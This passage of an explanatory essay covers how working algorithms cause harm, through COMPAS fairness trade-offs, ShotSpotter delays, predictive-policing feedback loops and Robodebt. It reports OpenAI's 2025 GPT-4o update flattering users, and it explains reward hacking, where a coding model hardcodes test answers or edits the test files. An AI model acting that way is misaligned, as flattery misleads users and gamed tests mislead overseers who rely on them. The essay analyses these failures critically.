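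Some of the same researchers later looked for similar mistakes elsewhere. Chicago Booth's *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021) distinguishes algorithms with the right target that work badly for an under-represented group from algorithms with the wrong target, and reports that the wrong target is "far more common". The usual remedy for bias, better representation in the training data, does not fix a wrong target. Later papers describe ways to check for wrong targets before a hospital relies on them. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* proposes a "proxy audit", in which the developer and the hospital establish what the target measures and for whom. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* describes a method that compared the three labels using 1,024 patient records, about 3% of those available.

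In April 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule that bans discrimination through "patient care decision support tools" in federally funded health programmes. The ban was due to take effect on 1 May 2025, according to *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools* (2025), a guide by the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte.

### When reasonable criteria conflict

Replacing a bad label assumes that everyone agrees on what the system should do. Sometimes a purpose such as "treat both groups fairly" has several sensible measurable versions, and no system can satisfy them all.

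The best-known dispute of this kind concerns COMPAS, a score from the company Northpointe that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. American judges use it when deciding bail and sentences. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica compared scores from Broward County, Florida, with what the defendants did over the next two years. The Harvard textbook chapter *Responsible Engineering* gives their main figures. Among people who did not reoffend, 44.9% of Black defendants had a high-risk score, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. Among people who did reoffend, 47.7% of white defendants had a low-risk score, compared with 28.0% of Black defendants. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe replied that a high-risk score was equally likely to be right for both groups.

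Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both sides had their facts right, and that the pattern ProPublica found follows from the property Northpointe defended. The argument rests on an identity that holds for any system that sorts people into high and low risk:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- p is the base rate, the share of the group that reoffends.
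- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people rated high risk who reoffend.
- FNR, the false-negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the system rates low risk.
- FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend but whom the system rates high risk.

The identity follows from counting. For example, two groups of 3,000 people might have base rates of 0.5 and 0.4, and a system might have a positive predictive value of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.35 in both.

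| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 1,500 | 1,200 |
| Reoffenders rated high risk (65%) | 975 | 780 |
| Everyone rated high risk (reoffenders are 60% of them) | 1,625 | 1,300 |
| People rated high risk who do not reoffend | 650 | 520 |
| All people who do not reoffend | 1,500 | 1,800 |
| False-positive rate | 43% | 29% |

In both groups, 60% of high-risk ratings are correct, and the system rates the same share of reoffenders as high-risk. But people who will not reoffend are about one and a half times as likely to be rated high-risk in the first group as in the second. When high-risk ratings are equally accurate in two groups with different reoffending rates, the groups must differ in the share of non-reoffenders rated high-risk, the share of reoffenders not rated high-risk, or both. The exception is a system whose high-risk ratings are never wrong, and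 no one can predict human behaviour that well.

In the Broward County data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants had a recorded reoffence. Among defendants COMPAS rated high-risk, roughly the same share of each group reoffended, at any cut-off of 4 or above on its ten-point scale. Because these shares were roughly equal but the groups' overall reoffence rates were not, COMPAS's error rates had to differ between the groups at all of those cut-offs. Northpointe could not have removed that difference by improving its code while keeping the shares equal.

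ProPublica's criterion matters most to a defendant who is not going to reoffend. If a high-risk rating added a year to a sentence, then at the rates in the table, people in the first group who would not have reoffended would serve on average about seven and a half weeks more than such people in the second. Criminal history did not fully explain the differences in Broward County. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk score were still 1.72 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants after Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, number of previous offences and seriousness of the charge.

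Northpointe's criterion matters most to a judge, who needs "high risk" to mean the same thing for every defendant. A court could give up that criterion and use a different cut-off for each race, but it would then treat people with the same score differently. Chouldechova calculates that if the court instead kept the PPVs equal and matched the false-positive rates, the system would have to miss about 70% of Black reoffenders. Chouldechova thinks letting the PPVs differ may be best in some cases, and finds that even a small difference gives developers much more freedom over the error rates.

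The right choice depends partly on which mistake is worse, and the sources disagree about that too. *Responsible Engineering* treats wrongly jailing someone as typically the more serious error in criminal justice. Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a reoffender costs between 2.6 and more than 15 times as much as a false alarm. A developer who picks a cut-off takes a position on which mistake is worse, even if nobody discussed it.

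Both sides of the dispute also relied on a proxy, because the data include only the reoffending that came to official notice. In 2015, American police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often than from the other, the base rates of 51% and 39% misstate the real difference. A high-risk score could then predict recorded reoffending equally well for both groups but actual reoffending better for one of them, much as Impact Pro was equally accurate across groups about costs but not about illness. A large body of research finds that such tools tend to predict better than professionals do, so Chouldechova does not conclude that courts should abandon them.

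### When optimisation widens the gap

In the hospital data, the gap between cost and need existed before anyone trained a model. Optimisation can also widen a small gap. Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being a good guide once people optimise for it. *Responsible Engineering* illustrates this with made-up numbers for a website whose owners want satisfied readers but can measure only clicks. At first the correlation between clicks and satisfaction is 0.8. The owners then train a model to maximise clicks, the model promotes clickbait, and the correlation drops to 0.2.

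Selection alone explains part of the gap between a system's objective and its purpose. Suppose that an article's clicks depend equally on its quality and on how misleading its headline is, and that the two are unrelated. An article that gets far more clicks than average will owe, on average, half of its lead to quality and half to the headline. A website that promotes only the most-clicked articles therefore gets both better articles and more misleading headlines. Once writers learn what the website promotes, they can put their effort into misleading headlines, which take less work than better articles, and quality may fall while clicks continue to rise.

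OpenAI had a version of this problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used at the time. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. AI researchers call this tendency to please the user sycophancy. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem.

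OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller account. In the last stage of training, the company uses reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it, among other things. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This feedback is useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy.

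OpenAI's tests before release did not reveal the problem. Its standard evaluations of the model's behaviour generally looked good. In A/B tests, which give a small number of users the new version and compare the results, people seemed to like it. Those tests counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to do well. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI's published guidelines explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but none of the tests before release measured it.

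OpenAI gave more weight to the good metrics than to the testers' unease, and finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It later called the decision to launch "the wrong call", added tests for sycophancy to its release process, and promised to block future launches over behaviour problems even when the metrics looked good.

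This account comes from the company itself, which calls its explanation of the cause an early assessment. The company reports no injuries, so the episode is better evidence of a hazard than of harm. It still shows how a developer can add a sensible signal, pass its own tests and release a model that works against the interests of the people who rated it highly.

Sycophancy can be seen as a mild form of reward exploitation, also known as reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way its developers did not want. Suppose developers reward a coding model whenever its program passes a set of tests. The model can earn the reward by solving the problem, by writing a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers, or, if it has access to the test files, by changing the tests. All three methods earn the same reward, so training strengthens whichever one the model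 tries successfully. This can happen even if the model has no intention to deceive anyone and the training software is working correctly.

A more capable model can find more ways to pass a test, including ways its developers never considered, so a reward that worked for one model may fail for its successor. Developers can make the reward harder to exploit by hiding some of the tests or having people review the code. But a program that passes hidden tests may still not work, and a rushed reviewer may approve code that only looks right.

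## How a sound system harms the setting it is put into, and how common that is

An AI system whose objective suits its purpose still shares staff, money and data with the work around it, and it can damage that work. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) calls this integration harm. Hoffmann, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), studied more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database and identified six ways in which AI hurts people. Three are deliberate: harmful design, misuse and attacks. The other three are unintentional. In an AI failure, the system makes errors, malfunctions or gives biased results. In a failure of human oversight, the people who should catch a bad result let it through. In integration harm, the system works as intended but causes harm as a side effect of being used in a setting it does not suit.

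The system's output may be correct. The harm comes from what people do because of it, or from what they no longer have time to do.

### Gunshot alerts and emergency calls in Chicago

ShotSpotter is a network of microphones on buildings and streetlights. Software picks out sounds that resemble gunfire and calculates where they came from. A reviewer at the company then checks the recording, and the police send officers to the spot. Cities buy it because residents report few shootings (about 12% of them, by one estimate). Between January 2017 and May 2018, Chicago introduced it in 12 of its 22 police districts.

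The police gave every alert Priority 1, the category for imminent threats to life, so the officers who answered the most urgent 911 calls also had to respond to the alerts. They had to search within 25 metres of each alert's location for victims, evidence and witnesses, which took about 20 minutes. *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology* (Topper and Ferrazares, 2024) counts about 70 of these dispatches a day. At roughly three officers each, they took about 75 officer-hours a day.

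Topper and Ferrazares wanted to know what this did to Priority 1 calls from the public between 2016 and 2022. Comparing response times before and after ShotSpotter would have been misleading, because violence rose across the city in 2020. They used a difference-in-differences design instead, which in its simplest form is a subtraction:

effect = (change in districts that got ShotSpotter) − (change in the other districts over the same period)

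Anything that affects the whole city appears in both terms and cancels out. The method assumes that response times in the two sets of districts would have moved in parallel without ShotSpotter. The two economists found little sign that the trends were diverging in the year before installation.

They found that dispatchers took about a minute longer to find a free officer, on top of an average of about five minutes. Officers arrived nearly two minutes later, on top of an average of about 13. The delays were longer when fewer officers were working.

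| Days compared | Increase in time to dispatch | Increase in time to arrival |
|---|---|---|
| All days | 23% | 13% |
| Days with more officer-hours than the median | 14% | 8% |
| Days with fewer officer-hours than the median | 27% | 17% |

Within the districts that had ShotSpotter, each extra alert in a day was associated with police being dispatched six seconds later and arriving eight seconds later. The chance that a Priority 1 call led to an arrest fell by 9%. Only about 3% of these calls lead to an arrest, so the fall amounts to roughly three fewer arrests per thousand calls. Arrests after gun-related calls did not change. Topper and Ferrazares's 2026 journal version reports almost the same effects for calls unrelated to gunfire: 22% on dispatch, 13% on arrival and 9% on arrests.

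Police also took 69 seconds longer to reach calls for emergency medical services. Chicago tells ambulance crews to wait for the police if a scene may be unsafe, so some patients may have waited longer for treatment. Topper and Ferrazares did not measure deaths or injuries.

The study has weaknesses. Officers did not record their arrival in about 45% of cases, though the dispatch times were complete. When Topper and Ferrazares left out the districts that never got ShotSpotter, the estimates stayed positive but became too imprecise to rely on. Chicago also opened new police data centres around the same time, but the results held when the economists controlled for them.

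A different doubt is whether there are enough ShotSpotter alerts to cause so much delay. *A Weak Justification for Dropping ShotSpotter* (2026), published in *City Journal*, a magazine of the Manhattan Institute think tank, points out that Chicago's police received 30,000 to 50,000 Priority 1 calls a month in 2024, but only 2,000 to 3,000 ShotSpotter alerts that no 911 call accompanied. A small addition to the work can still cause a large delay, especially when few officers are free. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, with one server and random arrivals, the average wait is proportional to ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of time the server is busy. If extra work raises ρ from 80% to 84%, the load grows by 5% but the average wait grows by 31%. A police district has many officers, so these figures illustrate the effect but do not describe Chicago.

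Chicago switched the sensors off in September 2024. The UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* reported that Priority 1 response times then fell by 4.2 minutes in areas that once had sensors. City Journal objected that this compared a spring and summer with an autumn and winter, when there are fewer calls. The project also compared the first nine months of 2024 with the same months of 2025, which avoids that problem. Response times fell by 2.36 minutes in areas that once had sensors and by 1.10 minutes elsewhere, a difference of 1.26 minutes. This is in the same direction as the earlier study's result and roughly the same size, but it is weaker evidence because the areas with sensors also had more crime and other things may have changed there.

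Whether ShotSpotter worked depends on whose purpose it is judged by. SoundThinking, the company that sells it, rejected the project's analysis in *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures*, and described its core purpose as detecting gunfire that nobody reports and getting responders there faster. By that standard the evidence is fairly good. Research in Chicago and Kansas City, summarised by the US National Institute of Justice, found that police reached gunfire faster. Connealy, Piza, Arietti and colleagues (2024) found that Chicago's police recovered more guns, but found no effect on fatal or non-fatal shootings, so the city did not get the reduction in violence it had hoped for. SoundThinking also claims 97% accuracy, but Topper and Ferrazares note that nobody has independently tested that figure.

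An evaluation that measured only the response to gunfire, the system's core purpose, would have missed the delays.

### Shift scheduling at Starbucks

In Chicago the harm came from competition for the same officers. A system can also save its owner money by making things harder for someone else. Hoffmann's example is software that Starbucks used to plan shifts around the number of customers it expected. Workers' schedules kept changing, often at short notice, and their weekly hours varied widely, which made it hard to budget or plan anything outside work.

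The saving comes out of the workers' pay. In a hypothetical café with six workers, the software forecasts a need for 120 hours of labour this week and 90 next week. If shifts are fixed, each person works 20 hours a week, and the café pays for 30 hours it doesn't need in the second week. If shifts follow the forecast, each person works only 15 hours in the second week, so the café saves 30 hours' pay and each worker loses a quarter of that week's income.

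A more accurate forecast would not help the staff, because it would let the café match their hours to demand even more closely. The hospital algorithm that used cost in place of need had a target that served the programme's purpose badly, whereas cutting labour costs was one purpose of the Starbucks software. Its objective did not account for the effects on staff. The makers could have limited how much anyone's hours changed from week to week, or required managers to publish shifts two weeks ahead. Either would have reduced the saving, the second because a forecast made two weeks early is less accurate.

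The evidence about Starbucks is much thinner than the evidence about Chicago. Hoffmann relies on a 2014 New York Times report and a database entry that describes the harm as alleged, and neither compares stores with and without the software. Hoffmann thinks it unlikely that Starbucks meant to cause hardship, but warns that intention is a matter of degree. A company that keeps using such a system after its staff have complained knows how it affects them.

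The people a system's objective leaves out are often people who never use the system. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) analyzed 499 publicly reported incidents and found that most harmed someone who had not interacted with the system directly. Many of these incidents involve deliberate misuse, so the finding doesn't measure how common integration harm is, but it suggests that a developer who studies only users can miss much of the harm.

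### Predictions that change their own data

A system can also distort the data it later learns from. Dobbe gives the example of predictive policing, in which arrests in heavily patrolled neighbourhoods shape the next forecast.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this loop with coloured balls in an urn. Each colour stands for a neighbourhood, and the mix of colours represents the recorded crime in each. Every day the police draw a ball at random, visit that neighbourhood and put the ball back. If they find a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour. Under the model's generous assumptions, officers discover crime at its true rate and every record is accurate.

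A simplified example shows how the loop works. Suppose a city sends out 1,000 patrols a month. A patrol finds a crime 10% of the time in neighbourhood A and 11% of the time in neighbourhood B. The city splits its patrols equally between the two in the first month, and after that in proportion to the incidents recorded in each the month before.

| Month | Patrols in A | Patrols in B | Incidents found in A | Incidents found in B |
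|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50 | 55 |
| 2 | 476 | 524 | 48 | 58 |
| 3 | 452 | 548 | 45 | 60 |
| 4 | 429 | 571 | 43 | 63 |
| 13 | 242 | 758 | 24 | 83 |
| 25 | 92 | 908 | 9 | 100 |

In month 2, B gets 52.4% of the patrols, which matches its share of the crime. But the city treats the next records as new evidence about crime, even though B's lead in them partly reflects its extra patrols. The ratio of B's patrols to A's therefore grows by 10% every month. After two years, B has about eleven times as many recorded incidents as A, although a patrol in B is only slightly more likely to find a crime than one in A.

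The forecasts would also look accurate to a police department that checked them against its own records. In month 25, the software predicts that B will have 90.8% of recorded incidents, and B has 91.5%.

The urn in Ensign and colleagues' model keeps its old balls, so it changes more slowly, but they prove that it reaches the same result. If one neighbourhood has even slightly more crime, the police eventually send every patrol there. If the two have equal crime, the long-run split depends on chance and on the starting records. When the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every split from 0% to 100% is equally likely.

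The researchers also ran the model with estimates of drug use in two parts of Oakland, California, starting from 609 and 379 past incidents. The first area should have received 56.7% of patrols, but the model sent all of them there. Adding crimes reported by residents reduced the error but did not remove it, even though the researchers assumed that residents report crime at its true rate. They then simulated a year of PredPol, a commercial product, 300 times. Its predictions varied widely from run to run and did not settle at the correct share.

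Their remedy is to discard some of the incidents that patrols discover, and a larger share of them where more patrols go. In month 25 of the example, the city would keep each incident from B with probability 9.2% and each from A with probability 90.8%. It would expect to keep about 9.2 from B and 8.4 from A, which puts B's share back at 52.4%. The police can do this without seeing inside the software, because it changes only the data they put in.

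These results come from mathematics and simulation, and they do not establish how far the feedback loop has operated in any real police force. Ensign and colleagues warn that their remedy may not work if discovered and reported crime do not follow true crime rates, and there is considerable evidence that reporting varies by area and type of crime.

### What the incident counts leave out

Hoffmann checked the six categories by applying them to a random sample of 200 incidents from the database. AI failure was by far the most common mechanism, linked to 89 incidents (44.5%), so integration harm played a part in considerably fewer. The categories overlap because one incident can involve several mechanisms, and in 48 cases it was impossible to tell whether someone had misused an ordinary system or built a harmful one.

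The sample probably understates integration harm. The database depends largely on journalists, who tend to report what is striking or already under debate. In September 2026, the five newest incidents on the AI Incident Database's front page concerned two police officers who had used licence-plate readers to track women, a man accused of making sexual deepfakes, a knife attacker who had used ChatGPT in his planning, and a medical transcription tool that had added a false claim of drug use to a patient's record. Each has a victim and an event that a reporter can describe. When officers respond to a 911 call two minutes late, it looks like an ordinary delay, and two economists needed seven years of records to connect such delays to ShotSpotter. Hoffmann also counts only harms with a direct link to a system's behaviour, and notes that harms that build up gradually rarely appear as incidents.

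Press reports can also lack the details needed to classify a case. Daniel Atherton, who has written many of the database's entries, told TIME that coverage of scams on Facebook or Instagram implicates Meta but doesn't report which tools the scammers used.

Hoffmann's definitions affect the counts too. AI failure includes bias, so COMPAS counts as a failure even though its unequal error rates came from arithmetic, not a malfunction. Some of the 89 systems may therefore have met their specifications. Conversely, Hoffmann treats borderline cases as unintentional unless evidence shows otherwise, so some deliberate harm may be counted as integration harm. The sample supports the claim that AI failure dominates reported incidents, but it can't show how often working systems cause harm, because nobody knows how many incidents go unreported or how many systems are in use.

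### The objection that many systems do not work

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* that critics of AI worry too much about systems that work. "Deployed AI systems often do not work," they write, and policymakers and scholars debate ethics without first asking whether the systems work. They borrow the word "criti-hype" for criticism that relies on a vendor's exaggerated claims and spreads them. For example, researchers who warn that recommendation algorithms control how people vote are accepting the industry's account of how powerful those algorithms are.

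Raji and colleagues reviewed a public list of more than 800 AI controversies to show how products fail. They found 283 in which the technology's failure had caused harm, and sorted the failures into four classes.

| Class | What it includes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | Tasks that make no sense, or for which the necessary data cannot exist | Inferring from people's faces whether they are criminals |
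| Engineering failures | Poor design, poor implementation, missing safety features | An Idaho formula for disability benefits, whose makers had to throw out two-thirds of their records as faulty |
| Failures after deployment | Changed conditions, attacks, unanticipated interactions | Las Vegas police used unsuitable photographs in almost half of a year's facial recognition searches |
| Communication failures | False, overstated or misleading claims | ScaleFactor sold AI bookkeeping that human accountants mostly did by hand |

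The researchers selected cases in which the technology had failed, so their list shows the variety of failures but not how common they are. Hoffmann's random sample is better evidence of frequency, and it supports the researchers, at least for incidents that the press reports.

They are also right that if a product doesn't work, nobody needs to weigh its benefits against its harms, because it has no benefits. Anyone who claims a working system caused harm should first show that it worked, and for ShotSpotter that proof is incomplete.

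But a critic can assume that a system works without flattering its vendor. Raji and colleagues class many predictive policing tools as practically impossible, because accurate data on when and where crimes occur will never exist. Ensign and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the vendor has that data, and find that the patrols still go wrong. This strengthens the criticism, because the vendor can no longer answer that better data will solve the problem. The assumption becomes criti-hype only when a critic presents it as a fact about the product.

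Fears about misspecified objectives do not depend on the industry being able to make AI carry out any clearly stated objective. Raji and colleagues argued in 2022 that they do, and called the fears extremely premature, but this part of the objection has become less convincing. The hospital algorithm did well on the measure its makers had chosen and still served its purpose badly, and so did OpenAI's sycophantic update in 2025.

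Some of the disagreement is about what it means to say a system works. Raji and colleagues count choosing the wrong target variable as a design failure, and their examples of products that do not work include a hospital algorithm that put healthy patients ahead of sick ones. They would probably accept most of the facts about such a case and object only to saying that the system worked.

### Whether the distinction is trivial

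A critic could extend the word "failure" further, to cover systems that go against intentions nobody wrote down. ShotSpotter would then have failed in Chicago, because it slowed responses to emergencies, which nobody there wanted. Counting every unwritten intention would make it false by definition that a system can work as intended and still cause harm, but counting only written ones seems to make that claim too obvious to be worth stating.

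Raji and colleagues would not count every intention when judging whether a system works. They consider "meeting stakeholder expectations" too broad a test because it mixes ethical concerns with performance. Judging a system only by its written requirements makes it easy to see that working systems can cause harm. It is still difficult to tell which harms come from working systems, and the answer affects what people should do about them.

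One way to find out is to imagine that every part met its specification and ask whether the harm would remain. Hoffmann describes an algorithm that Arkansas used to decide how many hours of home care disabled people received. The algorithm mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and gave wrong results for more than 19% of the people in the programme. Correct code would have prevented those errors. But perfect forecasts would leave the café's workers with the same unstable hours, and in Ensign and colleagues' model the harm occurs even though every record is accurate.

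Chicago's case is more mixed, because fewer false alarms would have saved officers some time, but detecting more real gunfire would have taken up more of their time. Topper and Ferrazares found that the delays appeared several months after installation. They suggest this was partly because the software improved as it received more data and so produced more alerts, though violence was also rising. If they are right, better detection made the delays worse.

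Different tests would have exposed the harm in each case, and different people could have prevented it.

| Case | Test that would expose the harm | Who could act, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Arkansas home care | Check the calculated hours for patients with each condition against the rules | The vendor, by correcting the code |
| ShotSpotter | Compare response times for other 911 calls in districts with and without sensors | The police, by adding officers or giving alerts a lower priority |
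| Starbucks scheduling | Track how much each worker's hours change and how much notice they get | The software's makers, by adding limits, or the company, by setting a notice period |
| Predictive policing | Run the software on simulated crime with known rates, or send some patrols at random | The police, by correcting the data for where patrols went |

Calling all four cases failures would not change the table. Checking the software against its own rules would have revealed the problem only in Arkansas. ShotSpotter's engineers could not have learned anything about 911 calls by testing their microphones, and they had no say in how many officers were on duty.

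Chicago could have run the test in the table during the rollout, when some districts had sensors and others were still waiting for them. The test would have had to run for several months, because the delays took longer than a few weeks to appear.

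## How scale turns small error rates into many injured people

A delay of a minute or two does no harm on most emergency calls, but Chicago's police take tens of thousands of urgent calls a month, so even a small chance of harm on each call can add up to several injured people. Likewise, an error rate that would be unremarkable in one official can injure thousands of people when a single system decides every case.

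### Counting wrong decisions

The expected number of wrong decisions is the number of decisions, N, times the error rate, p:

expected wrong decisions = N × p

A benefits officer who decides 1,000 claims a year and gets 2% wrong makes 20 mistakes. A program that decides a million claims and gets 1% wrong makes 10,000. If a thousand officers would otherwise have decided the same million claims, the program halves the number of mistakes. The total rises when an organisation uses the program to make decisions it could not previously afford, which is tempting because each extra decision costs almost nothing.

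An overall error rate can also be much lower than the share of accusations that are wrong. Suppose an agency screens a million claims, 1% of which are fraudulent, with a detector that correctly classifies 95% of fraudulent claims and 95% of honest ones.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged | 9,500 | 49,500 | 59,000 |
| Not flagged | 500 | 940,500 | 941,000 |

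Only about one in six flagged claims is fraudulent. Honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 99 to 1, so the 5% of honest claims that the detector wrongly flags far outnumber the 95% of fraudulent claims that it catches. If 20% of claims were fraudulent, the same detector would be right about five times in six. A vendor that tested it on a sample rich in fraud could therefore report excellent results that the agency would never get.

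The harm depends on what the agency does with a flag. If an officer reads the file first, a mistaken flag wastes some of the officer's time. If the agency stops payment at once, 49,500 honest claimants lose their income.

### Errors that arrive together

Two systems with the same error rate can produce very different numbers of errors in a given month. Let r be the correlation between errors in any two cases. It is 0 if an error in one case reveals nothing about the next, and 1 if the cases are always right or wrong together. The variance of the number of errors, a measure of how widely it spreads around its average, is then:

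variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

Each case contributes p(1 − p) on its own, which gives the first part of the formula. Each case also shares some variation with the N − 1 others, which gives the part in square brackets. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, measures the typical distance from the average. For 100,000 decisions and an error rate of 1%, the average is 1,000 errors whatever the correlation, but the standard deviation depends heavily on it.

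| Correlation r | Standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 31 errors |
| 0.01 | 995 errors |
| 1 | 9,950 errors |

When errors are independent, bad luck in some cases offsets good luck in others, and the total nearly always falls between 940 and 1,060. When the correlation between errors, r, is 1, there is a 99% chance of no errors and a 1% chance of 100,000. Even a correlation of 0.01 makes the standard deviation about as large as the average, because each case has 99,999 others that can go wrong with it. Adding more cases does not make the total more predictable, since a shared cause pushes them all in the same direction.

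Human officials make correlated errors too, because they share manuals, training and prejudices. But an officer who misreads a rule affects only the cases they handle, and a colleague may notice the mistake. If a program contains the same misreading, everyone in the same circumstances gets the same wrong answer, and gets it again if they reapply.

### Time to detection, and the limits of review

Errors accumulate until somebody finds and stops them:

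harm before correction = decisions per week × error rate × weeks to detection

Suppose an agency replaces its officers with a program that has a quarter of their error rate but makes 50 times as many decisions. In either case, 26 weeks pass before anyone notices the problem. Everyone who receives a wrong decision appeals, and the agency's review team can hear 100 appeals a week.

| | Officers | Program |
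|---|---|---|
| Decisions per week | 400 | 20,000 |
| Error rate | 4% | 1% |
| Wrong decisions per week | 16 | 200 |
| Wrong decisions in 26 weeks | 416 | 5,200 |
| Appeals the team can hear in 26 weeks | 2,600 | 2,600 |
| People still waiting | 0 | 2,600 |

Someone who appeals at the end of this period will wait another 26 weeks. The agency can double the program's output overnight, but it has to recruit and train each new reviewer. To review the same share of decisions as before, it would need 50 times as many reviewers, and their salaries could cancel the savings that justified the program.

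Assuming that everyone appeals is also optimistic. People have to realise that a decision is wrong and then find the time and evidence to contest it. Even a successful appeal normally corrects one decision and leaves the rule that produced it in place.

### Robodebt

All of these problems arose in Robodebt, an Australian government debt-recovery scheme. It used a fixed rule, not machine learning, and a clerk could have applied the rule with a calculator. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through its Centrelink programme, ran the scheme from 2015 to 2019. A royal commission later investigated, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the overview of the commission's findings.

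Australian income support depends on what a person earns in each fortnight. The tax office's records showed only what an employer had paid over a longer period, often a whole financial year. The department compared these records with the earnings that people had declared and told them to explain any difference online. If someone did not reply, could not explain the difference or agreed with the employer's total, the system spread that total evenly across the fortnights and recalculated the person's benefit using the average. The department then demanded repayment of any benefit above the recalculated amount.

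In a simplified example with invented benefit rates, someone earns $1,500 a fortnight from July to December, then leaves work to study and receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight from January to June. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100.

| | July–December (13 fortnights) | January–June (13 fortnights) |
|---|---|---|
| Fortnightly pay on the payslips | $1,500 | $0 |
| Fortnightly pay after averaging | $750 | $750 |
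| Benefit received | None | $500 |
| Benefit due according to the payslips | None | $500 |
| Benefit due after averaging | None | $175 |

The student owes nothing, but averaging produces a debt of $325 for each of 13 fortnights, or $4,225 in total. The 10% penalty that the department often added would raise it to $4,647.50. A careful student would confirm the year's total of $19,500 online because it is correct, and doing so would trigger the averaging.

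Deanna Amato had also worked full-time for the first half of a financial year and then studied. The department claimed $2,754 from her. After she went to court, it recalculated the overpayment as $1.48, according to Victoria Legal Aid (2019), which represented her.

The averaging rule depended on the assumption that people earn the same amount every fortnight, but hardly any did. Peter Whiteford analysed government data for the royal commission and described the results on Austaxpolicy. Among benefit recipients with earnings, the share whose income was stable over a financial year ranged from under 3% on youth payments to between 5% and 10% on parenting payments. Averaging increased some debts and worked in the recipient's favour in other cases, but the department had never modelled how often each happened.

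Before Robodebt, the department found about 300,000 discrepancies a year in the same tax records and investigated the 20,000 or so that looked most serious, according to *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), a report by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman. An officer checked the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, required the employer to provide details. Under Robodebt, the department stopped asking employers. People had to find payslips that were several years old, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Department staff left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would reply online. Trials in 2015 had shown that only about 40% of people made contact.

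In September 2016 the department began sending 20,000 notices a week, about the number of cases it had previously reviewed in a year. By 27 January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those it had put through the online system. It then had to bring in many temporary staff to handle enquiries.

The public noticed the errors within months. By January 2017 newspapers were full of reports of wrong debts, and one report described a young man's suicide. The royal commission concluded in its overview that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by then, yet averaging continued for almost three more years. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal repeatedly set debts aside because averaging alone could not prove them. The department recalculated those people's debts and went on averaging everyone else's income. Few outsiders could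 see the pattern, because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. For Robodebt, the formula therefore has to count the weeks until the government stopped the scheme, not just until people detected the error.

Smaller errors can last much longer. Centrelink also used a separate method, income apportionment, to estimate fortnightly earnings when someone's pay cycle did not match its reporting periods. After a court approved a revised method, the government had to recalculate the earlier debts. According to government figures in the University of Sydney's *The ghost of robodebt* (2025), the median debt was $330, an amount few people would hire a lawyer to dispute, and the debts had been owed for an average of 19 years.

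Robodebt was also unlawful. The law based entitlement on actual fortnightly income, and government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply. The Cabinet proposal did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the calculation of payments would not change. In November 2019 the government conceded Amato's case (Victoria Legal Aid, *Explainer*, 2019) and stopped raising debts from averaged income alone. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One of them had intentionally misled another department while the Cabinet proposal was being prepared.

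These findings make Robodebt a poor example of innocent error. The online system also had faults, sometimes deleting income that people had declared or counting the same earnings twice. But averaging produced false debts even when the software worked correctly, and honest officials applying the same rule at the same volume would have caused much of the same harm.

In all, the government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them. These figures come from *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the Federal Court judgment that approved the latest settlement. The government had already agreed in 2020 to refund the money and cancel the unpaid debts. It paid a further $112 million under a 2021 settlement, before the royal commission uncovered evidence of what officials had known.

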